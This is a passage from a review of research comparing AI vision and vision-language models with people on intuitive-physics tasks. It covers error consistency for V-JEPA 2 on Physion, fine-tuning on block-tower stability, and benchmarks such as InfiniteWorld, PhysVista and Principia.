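Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to object recognition. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, scored 0.71 with each other. CORnet-S therefore made nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes hardly resembled people's.

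The measure is easy to apply to Physion because the question has only two answers. If two observers give the same answer, they must both be right or both be wrong, so the observed agreement is still 73.6%. If the human majority is right on about 79% of clips, as Bear and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty suggests, and V-JEPA 2's majority vote is right on about 74%, then

expected agreement = 0.79 × 0.74 + 0.21 × 0.26 ≈ 0.64

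error consistency = (0.736 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.27

The same calculation for the two halves of the human group gives about 0.86. V-JEPA 2 shares some of people's mistakes, but much of its kappa of 0.48 comes from the model and people both usually being right.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency by imagining that one observer copies some of the other's answers and answers independently the rest of the time. When the two are equally accurate, error consistency is the share of answers copied. V-JEPA 2 and the human majority differ slightly in accuracy, and correcting for this raises the share from 27% to about 29%. V-JEPA 2 therefore agrees with the majority about as often as a system that copied the majority's answers on three clips in ten and answered independently on the rest.

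Error consistency is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Physion as a whole fits this advice well, but a single Physion scenario has too few clips, and people are too accurate on *IntPhys 2*.

### One person against the crowd

Li and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 disagrees with people 5.5 times as often as people disagree with one another (26.4% against 4.8%). But the 4.8% is the disagreement between two crowds of about 50 people, and a single person disagrees with a crowd much more often.

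A person's expected agreement with the majority on a clip is the share of people who gave the more popular answer. Averaging this share over all the clips gives the ceiling for one person. The individual responses give its exact value, and the published summaries give an estimate.

The average person is right on 74.2% of clips. When the majority is right, being right and agreeing with the majority are the same thing. On the clips where most people are wrong, the average person is right only 30.7% of the time, and so agrees with the majority 69.3% of the time. If the majority is wrong on 21% of clips,

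one person's agreement with the majority = 74.2% + 0.21 × (69.3% − 30.7%) ≈ 82%

The 21% is uncertain, but Bear and colleagues' breakdown limits it to between 10% and 32%, so one person's agreement would be between 78% and 87%.

| Compared with the human majority | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another crowd | 95% |
| One person | About 82% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74% |
| A system as accurate as V-JEPA 2, with unrelated mistakes | About 64% |

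Across the whole range of estimates, V-JEPA 2 is about halfway between one person and a system whose mistakes are unrelated to people's. It disagrees with the majority about 1.5 times as often as one person does, a real difference but much smaller than 5.5 times.

V-JEPA 2's answer is a majority vote of eight probes, but it is more like one person's settled opinion than a poll of eight people, because the probes all use the same encoder and learned from the same clips. Any two of them gave the same answer on about 84% of clips.

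For the same reason, V-JEPA 2's apparent confidence is hard to interpret. Its probes mostly agreed while people were divided on about three times as many clips as the reverse. But eight probes of the same encoder would tend to agree with one another more often than 100 different people would, whatever the encoder had learned.

### Which clips are difficult

Li and colleagues also measured how difficult each clip was for people and for V-JEPA 2. The two measures correlated at 0.38, so difficulty for people explains about 14% of the variation in difficulty for V-JEPA 2.

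One person's answers wouldn't correlate perfectly with the crowd's. In Bear and colleagues' breakdown, 10% of clips are hard for people, 22% are of medium difficulty and 68% are easy. If people's average accuracy on these groups is about 20%, 50% and 90%, one person's right and wrong answers would correlate with the crowd's accuracy at only about 0.56. V-JEPA 2's 0.38 is lower, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with a perfect correlation of 1 would suggest.

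V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4% on the clips that most people got wrong, while people scored 30.7%. Li and colleagues rightly warn against taking this as evidence that the model reasons better about physics. Choosing clips because people fail on them guarantees a low human score, so almost any other system will do better.

V-JEPA 2 gets 50% on the clips that people find difficult and about 79% on the rest. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, it would get about 73% on both groups, matching its overall score. Whatever makes these clips difficult for people, such as a hidden object or a finely balanced start, evidently makes many of them difficult for V-JEPA 2 too.

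On *Physion++*, V-JEPA 2 got 70.4% right, about ten points more than people in Tung and colleagues' study, and disagreed with the human majority on 50.1% of clips. Li and colleagues present this as supplementary evidence that the disagreement extends beyond Physion. But about eight people judged each clip, so the majority answer is unstable. Judging by the correlation between halves of the group, the majority of another eight people would differ from the first on very roughly a third of the clips.

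Even unrelated mistakes would not easily explain disagreement as high as 50.1%. If V-JEPA 2 is right on 70% of clips and the human majority on 60%, unrelated mistakes would produce disagreement on about 46%. Perhaps V-JEPA 2 and people tend to fail on different clips. Some human answers may also be matched to the wrong clips, an easy mistake when the two clips in a pair look the same at the start of the prediction phase. Until someone checks this, the *Physion++* result adds little.

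### What the probe learned

The probes got far more training on the task than people did. Their training clips came from the same simulator settings as the test clips, so a probe could learn how things usually turn out in Physion, such as how close a domino generally has to be to the target for the two to touch. V-JEPA 2's probes got 90.6% on their training clips and 73.2% on new ones, so they had partly memorised the training set.

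The claim of human-level accuracy therefore applies to V-JEPA 2 after further training on 8,000 examples from this game. People may have a different advantage because they have spent their lives around real falling objects, but the comparison still doesn't show that V-JEPA 2's original training gave it human-level prediction.

The probe may also cause some of the disagreement. It learned from the true outcomes, including flukes that almost nobody would predict, so its training pushed it away from people's mistakes. Li and colleagues found that all three models shared more errors with one another than with people. But the models also had the same probe design, training clips and correct answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the probe's effect from the encoders'.

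One remedy is to test the probe on a scenario it has not seen. *Time-JEPA* did this with V-JEPA 2.1 and seven of the Physion scenarios. Extra training on measurements such as vehicle speed and joint angles barely changed the model's accuracy when the probe had trained on all seven scenarios, but when the test scenario was new to the probe, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points over a control model trained only on the videos. Training a probe on every scenario may therefore hide differences between encoders.

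Researchers could also train the probe on people's answers instead of the true outcomes, then test it on clips not used in training. If its agreement with the majority rose from 74% to about 82%, V-JEPA 2's features would contain the information needed to answer as people do, and much of the disagreement would come from the original probe. If agreement stayed at 74%, the features would be the more likely cause.

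### Do the different mistakes rule out simulation?

To find out why V-JEPA 2 and people disagree, Li and colleagues described each clip with 89 features from the simulator. Some features covered the scene, such as the objects' masses, and others covered the motion that viewers could see. A third group covered what happened afterwards, including when contact occurred and how many events led up to it. They then used these features to try to predict how much the model and people disagreed on each clip.

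Scene features and visible motion predicted the disagreement worse than guessing its average every time (*R*² = −0.32). The later events explained some of the variation (*R*² = 0.29). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement arises when people and models predict the future, not when they take in the scene.

The analysis is hard to interpret because the later events are tied to the correct answer. For example, contact has a time only if it happens. When two observers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so information about the correct answer helps predict where they will disagree, whatever methods they use. Suppose V-JEPA 2 misses contacts that come at the end of a long chain of knocks. The length of the chain would then predict disagreement whether V-JEPA 2 simulated the chain badly or didn't simulate it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this connection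 and call the analysis suggestive.

The negative result for visible features is also weak. When a regression does worse than guessing the average, it has usually fitted noise in its training data, which can easily happen with 66 features and 1,200 clips. The same features did somewhat better than chance at the simpler task of sorting clips into high and low disagreement.

Li and colleagues also found that V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed on only 10.5% of the clips in which the objects were already touching when the video stopped, compared with 26.8% of the rest. But just 3.2% of clips were of this kind, so the lower figure represents about four disagreements in 38 clips. These clips are also easy, and V-JEPA 2 and people can't disagree often when both are nearly always right. The disagreement rate didn't reliably change with how far ahead they had to predict, which doesn't fit well with the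 idea that V-JEPA 2 fails because it can't simulate how events unfold.

DPI-Net is the best evidence that a system can simulate physical events and still make different mistakes from people. It simulates by moving particles forward in time step by step, and it came close to people's accuracy on Physion. But on the clips that people found hardest, its answers were uncorrelated with theirs. We therefore can't conclude from V-JEPA 2's mistakes that it doesn't simulate.

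Li and colleagues' probes also used only the encoder's features from the opening frames, not V-JEPA 2's predictor, which is the part most likely to do something like simulation. Predictors did not improve the 2021 vision models' results, but the same may not be true of V-JEPA 2 and would need to be tested.

V-JEPA 2's encoder, combined with a probe trained on true outcomes, makes noticeably different mistakes from a typical person. This is some evidence that the system doesn't run the same noisy simulation that Battaglia and colleagues proposed for people, because a system that did should misjudge the same finely balanced scenes about as often as a person does. The result doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 simulates in some other way, relies on cues, or does some of each.

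Questions about events that never happened would be a better test, because a viewer can't answer them just by extending the motion on screen. Yang and colleagues tested their system on CLEVRER, a set of videos of simple objects sliding around a tabletop. They gave it the objects' recorded paths but stopped it from running the simulation. Its accuracy at predicting what would happen next barely changed, from 60% to 61%, but its accuracy on what would have happened if one object had been absent fell from 72% to 16%.

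Researchers could add the same kind of question to Physion. They could show people and models the opening of a clip, name one of the objects, and ask whether the red and yellow objects would still touch if that object were missing. For a fair comparison, the probe should not be trained on questions about missing objects.

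## Vision-language models on tests designed for people

Researchers can give vision-language models the same pictures and questions they give people, which makes the scores easier to compare with human ones. But a wrong answer can come from misreading the picture or the question as well as from poor reasoning about physics.

### Block towers, Jenga and colliding balls

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) gave tests from cognitive science to five models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three small open models (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2).

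The intuitive-physics test used 100 photographs of real wooden towers, two to four blocks high, and the task was to judge whether each tower was stable. This is hard even for people, and the 107 who took the test averaged 65.6% correct. GPT-4V was the only model that scored reliably above chance. The paper reports GPT-4V's result as an odds ratio of 2.6, which corresponds to at most about 62% correct if half the towers were stable. The standard error on 100 photographs is about five percentage points, so accuracy alone can't show that GPT-4V did worse than people.

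GPT-4V's answers fit people's poorly. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used a regression to predict each person's answers, first from GPT-4V's answers and then from the human average. GPT-4V's answers explained 6.6% of the variation, compared with 35.4% for the human average. That comparison is a little harsh, because an average of 107 people can show that a tower is a borderline case, which a single yes or no can't. One typical person's answers would probably also explain less than 35.4%.

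The causal tests measured whether models could predict what would happen if an object were missing. In one test, the models had to predict how many red blocks would fall from each of 42 rendered stacks if the grey block were removed. GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to human accuracy and beat a baseline that always guessed half the blocks. But if only a few blocks usually fall, a model could beat that baseline by always answering "two".

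In another test, people and models saw 18 drawings of two colliding balls, with arrows for their paths, and judged whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. Fuyu's answers matched people's best, explaining 18.5% of the variation, compared with 69.8% for the comparison among people. GPT-4V gave every drawing the maximum rating of 100. Whenever the researchers asked Fuyu for the colour of the white background, it answered "pink", apparently because the prompt mentioned a pink gate. Because there were so few drawings and Fuyu failed the simple colour question, its lead is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

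### Training a model on the tower question

The same group then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2-VL models on 10,000 rendered pictures at a time. Some models learned to judge whether towers were stable, and others whether any blocks in a pyramid would fall if a red one were missing.

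The trained models reached human-level accuracy on towers of two to four blocks, getting 68% to 83% right, compared with 62% to 71% for people. But a model trained on only towers or only pyramids failed on the other, even though judging a three-block pyramid with one block removed is the same as judging a two-block tower. The model trained on small rendered towers did no better than chance on the photographs of two-block and three-block towers. A model trained on both tasks did well on both, so the models were large enough to learn them.

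The group also trained a model on people's answers instead of the correct ones, much like the experiment suggested above for V-JEPA 2's probe. They collected one person's judgement for each of the 10,000 small towers, and only 63.5% of these judgements were correct. The table gives each model's average error consistency with individual people, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Tested on | Trained on correct answers | Trained on people's answers |
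|---|---|---|
| Rendered towers | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Photographs of real towers | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Rendered pyramids | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Training on people's answers doubled the models' agreement with people on towers, and most of the gain carried over to photographs. So at least some of the disagreement comes from what researchers train the models to answer. The same could be true of V-JEPA 2 on Physion.

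Children learn about blocks by stacking them and watching them fall, which suggests that models might need to act as well as look. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (February 2026). The model was given a picture of a tower with one block out of place and had to estimate how far to move that block. In the interactive version, it proposed 16 answers per picture, and a program gave each one a reward of up to 20 based on where the block would end up. In the other version, the model learned from correct answers.

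| Trained to | Tested on | By reward | From correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | The same task | 94% | 97% |
| Move the top block sideways | The same task | 20.0 of 20 | 20.0 of 20 |
| Move the top block sideways | Judging stability | 79% | 62% |
| Move a block on the floor sideways | Moving the top block sideways | 0.0 of 20 | −0.1 of 20 |
| Judge stability | Photographs of real towers | 60% | 59% |

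The 79% comes from the paper's table, but the text gives 62% for the same model. That is also the figure for the other kind of training, so either the 79% or the 62% for this model is probably a copying error. If 79% is right, it is the best sign of transfer in the study, and it favours training through interaction.

Otherwise, interaction made little difference. After either kind of training, the model scored almost perfectly on most of the tasks it had practised, but neither kind produced reliable transfer. A larger model with 32 billion parameters did no better after interactive training.

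A model can get near-perfect scores without knowing much physics. Every block is the same size and only one is out of place, so the tower falls when the top block sticks out by more than half its width. A model can learn that cut-off as a distance in the picture, which would explain why it fails when the displaced block is on the floor.

Some of the transfer failures also came from the format of the answers rather than the physics. A model trained to return two numbers kept returning two when the new task asked for one. It scored 5.4 out of 20, but 12.8 when the researchers counted only answers in the right format. On the stability question, an unreadable answer scored −1 and a wrong one scored 0. The same model averaged −0.26, so at least a quarter of its answers were unreadable.

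The interaction was also limited, because the model never saw the tower fall after its own move. The researchers also tried a version that showed the model the results of two earlier moves. It learned that task well but could not then do the single-picture version. None of these experiments came close to the amount of interaction a child gets from dropping the same block fifty times, from different heights and onto different things.

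### Minimal Video Pairs and CausalVQA

Video questions add motion, which the tower pictures lack. Two of the three benchmarks on Meta FAIR's leaderboard ask such questions and include human scores. On one of them, Minimal Video Pairs, a pair counts only if both answers are right, and guessing would earn 25%. Krojer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that people scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%.

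The pair rule makes that gap look larger than scoring each question separately would. A model that gets 40.2% of pairs right could be answering anywhere from 40% to 70% of single questions correctly, depending on how often it gets exactly one of the two right. For people the range is 93% to 96%. The gap is still wide, but the pair scores of 93% and 40% aren't directly comparable with ordinary accuracy scores.

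V-JEPA 2 slightly beat the human score in Punzo and colleagues' tests, although it used a trained probe and was tested only on the plausibility questions. The videos and a good encoder's features evidently contain the information needed for many of the answers, so the 2025 language models may have scored poorly partly because of how they turn visual features into answers.

CausalVQA contains questions about real-world videos. They cover what will happen next, what would have happened otherwise, what might happen under a new condition, how to reach a goal, and what is going on. The leaderboard scores models on 793 pairs of questions whose answers Meta FAIR keeps private. Foss, Evans and colleagues, who built the benchmark in 2025, reported human accuracy of about 85%. The models they tested scored well below that, especially on hypothetical questions and questions about what happens next.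 Those models date from mid-2025, and on both benchmarks the model scores will go out of date much sooner than the human scores.

### When ordinary physics gives the wrong answer

A model can answer many physical questions without looking at the scene by assuming that things behave as they usually do on Earth. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, October 2026) uses scenes where that assumption fails. A simulator changes the direction or strength of gravity, the friction, the bounciness or the air resistance, or adds a sideways force that makes moving objects follow curved paths. The benchmark has 15,229 questions about 3,382 simulated videos.

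The most direct task is to identify which aspect of physics differs from normal. One of the four options is always that nothing differs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a persistent preference for familiar physics. The table shows how six models answered when they were given the frames in order. The first column of figures is calculated from the published accuracies on all scenes and on altered scenes.

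| Model | Said "nothing differs" on normal scenes (right) | Said "nothing differs" on altered scenes (wrong) | Named the right change on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 64% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 35% | 31% |
| Gemma4-12B | 36% | 33% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 10% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | 5% | 53% |

The conclusion fits Qwen3.8-27B very well but not the GPT-5.6 models. On altered scenes, GPT-5.6 Sol chose "nothing differs" only 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Instead, it reported a change in nearly two thirds of the scenes where the physics was normal.

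Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally good at telling altered scenes from normal ones. Both scored about 64% when we average the share of normal scenes called normal and the share of altered scenes called altered. They differed in the answer they gave when uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at naming the change, although it was also allowed a far longer answer.

Would people fall back on Earth physics too? Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their human reviewers only checked whether the questions were usable. People would surely notice a ball falling upwards. A change in the strength of gravity is another matter, because the time an object takes to fall is

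*t* = √(2*h* / *g*)

where *h* is the height and *g* is the strength of gravity. Cutting gravity to a quarter doubles the time, and so does making the drop four times as high. A viewer who doesn't know how big the objects are can't tell a small scene with weak gravity from a large scene with normal gravity.

The models had less information than a person watching the video, because they received only 12 still frames with no times attached. The frames showed the shape of a path but not how long the fall took. For some of these scenes, "nothing differs" may be the most sensible answer. People had difficulty with the hidden properties in *Physion++*, which suggests that they would miss many of the subtler changes.

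A human baseline would be easy to add, with one group watching the full videos and another seeing only the 12 frames given to the models. If the second group also answered "nothing differs" on most scenes with weak gravity, the models' answers on those scenes would not be evidence that they assume Earth gravity regardless of what the frames show.

### Explaining an event and noticing a fault

A model might be good at explaining physical events and still fail to notice when one is impossible. In autumn 2026, *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on real and generated videos. The results include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which seem to be the strongest models with published scores on any of the tests in this section. The table compares them with earlier models from the same companies.

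| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the mechanism behind an event | 57% | 78% | 69% | 77% |
| Pick out every physical principle that is broken (F1) | 33% | 44% | 41% | 52% |
| Choose a change that would make an impossible event possible | 71% | 88% | 82% | 87% |
| Predict what happens next | 48% | 47% | 48% | 59% |
| Say what would happen under a changed condition | 34% | 45% | 37% | 50% |
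| Put four shuffled frames in order | 41% | 83% | 52% | 91% |
| Estimate the size ratio of two objects | 43% | 35% | 25% | 35% |

The two rows use different scales, so the drop from 78% to 44% is not a direct measure of the gap between explaining and noticing. A mechanism question has one right option, while a violation question can have several and is scored by F1, which falls with both missed principles and wrongly chosen ones. If a video breaks two principles and a model picks one of them plus a wrong one, its F1 on that video is 50%, even though it spotted a real fault. Ordinary accuracy would count the whole answer as either right or wrong.

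The third row is also evidence against a general failure to notice faults. Both new models chose the right fix almost nine times in ten, which requires working out what is wrong with the event. The options may have helped by pointing to the possible faults.

The models did less well when they had to judge plausibility without such hints. When asked which of two videos was more plausible, GPT-6 Sol was right 54% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 57% of the time. Many models tended to choose one video even when both were real and plausible. The two new models' plausibility ratings from 1 to 5 correlated moderately with the reference ratings, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.57. Some of this correlation could come from recognising generated video, because Peng and colleagues gave every real clip the top rating.

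*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests only whether models detect violations of physics. Each scene contains two objects, so their motion can be compared without knowing their real size. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on identical ramps with the same friction must reach the bottom together, whatever the camera or the scale. The model receives the video and answers PASS or FAIL.

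| Model | Average over eight kinds of scene | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 90% (springs) | 47% (rolling cylinders) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 84% (springs) | 44% (bouncing) |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 54% | 64% (sliding blocks) | 43% (rolling cylinders) |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 50% | 59% (springs) | 41% (momentum) |

Thozhiyoor and colleagues take these scores as a sign of a limit in the models' architecture. Four models are too few to support that, particularly when Gemini 3 Flash scored 84% on sliding blocks and 90% on springs. Models could also use whether a clip looks real or simulated as a shortcut, because the real recordings all show correct physics and the violations all come from a simulator.

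This also probably isn't intuitive physics. Many people would probably expect the heavier block to reach the bottom of the ramp first, and few would know that a solid cylinder rolls down faster than a hollow one, let alone by how much. These are facts from a physics course. The main results include no human scores, and on several of these scenes people might do no better than Gemini.

The gap between explaining and noticing is plausible but not well measured. A fair test would show people and models the same clips, half of them showing possible events, and ask whether each event could happen, then why or why not. Scoring both answers by plain accuracy would show whether the models lag further behind people on one question than on the other.

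### Is the trouble in the physics or in the seeing?

Defenders of the models can argue that these tests mostly detect poor vision. To judge whether a tower is stable, a viewer has to see how far each block sticks out, and a model that can't see this will fail however much physics it has learned. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues partly accept this argument, since most of the 2023 models they tested could not even list the colours of the blocks from top to bottom.

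GPT-4V and Claude 3 could list the colours but judged stability poorly. Naming colours is far easier than measuring an overhang, so their success with colours doesn't show that they saw the scene well enough to judge stability. The 2026 models still seem weak at measurement. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got about 80% right on spatial questions in *PhysVista* but only 35% when estimating the relative size of objects. Yang and colleagues' system made most of its errors when reconstructing the scene, which also suggests a weakness in measurement.

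Peng and colleagues argue that perception can't be the whole explanation, because models that rank high on perception can rank low on reasoning. GPT-5.2 ranked third of 16 models on their perception tasks and 14th on their reasoning tasks. But the perception average includes naming camera movements and recognising when a question has no certain answer. A model could do well on those tasks and still miss a collision that a reasoning question depends on.

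The training studies provide better evidence against the eyesight explanation. The towers and pyramids in the 2025 study use the same kind of coloured blocks in the same grey room. A model that does well on pyramids can evidently see the blocks, so its failure on towers must come from something else. In the 2026 study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could read both the tower's stability and the top block's offset from the untrained model's internal features, although the model judged stability much less accurately. This shows that the model had the relevant detail but made poor use of it in its answers. They warn that it doesn't prove the model had worked out anything physical, because a few pixels along the middle of the picture were enough to determine stability.

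To check whether models use motion, *InfiniteWorld* presents the same frames in order, shuffled, or not at all.

| Model, October 2026 | Question text only | Shuffled frames | Frames in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.7% | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.1% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.5% | 41.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemma4-12B | 31.0% | 38.3% | 38.2% |

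The GPT-5.6 models lost most of the benefit of the frames when the frames were shuffled. The other models did nearly as well with shuffled frames as with ordered ones, so they were probably using the positions of objects rather than their motion. A model that hardly uses motion will fail questions about motion no matter what it has learned about physics.

Some of the questions were also nearly impossible to answer from the frames. In one task, the model must judge whether an object is higher or lower at one moment than at another, for example at 1.19 seconds than at 0.69 seconds, but the frames have no timestamps and no question includes frames from both moments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.5% on this task, slightly below the 47.1% it would have scored by always answering "about the same height". Low scores on this task are therefore not evidence about how well a model understands physics.

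Zhang and colleagues asked each question about altered physics twice, with the options in a different order, and Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer both times for only 67% of the videos. Wording matters less in the 2025 training study, where the researchers found that the model's free-text answers agreed with the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Answer format was more clearly a problem in the 2026 study, where some answers were unreadable. But a related model that had learned to place the top block needed only a few steps of extra training to judge stability, fewer than a model without that earlier training, so it had learned something useful that did not yet show in its answers to the new task.

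The failures therefore have several causes, and the mix differs between models. Poor measurement and missing frames could explain much of the *InfiniteWorld* and *Principia* results, but not why a model handles pyramids and fails on towers made of the same blocks.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest separating the causes by giving the model the physical details in symbolic form. For a tower, that could be a list of each block's size and position. If the model then judged stability correctly, the problem would be in extracting those numbers from the picture. If it still failed, improving its vision would not help. Comparisons with people should still use pictures, because people are used to looking at towers, not coordinates, and the list would test them poorly.
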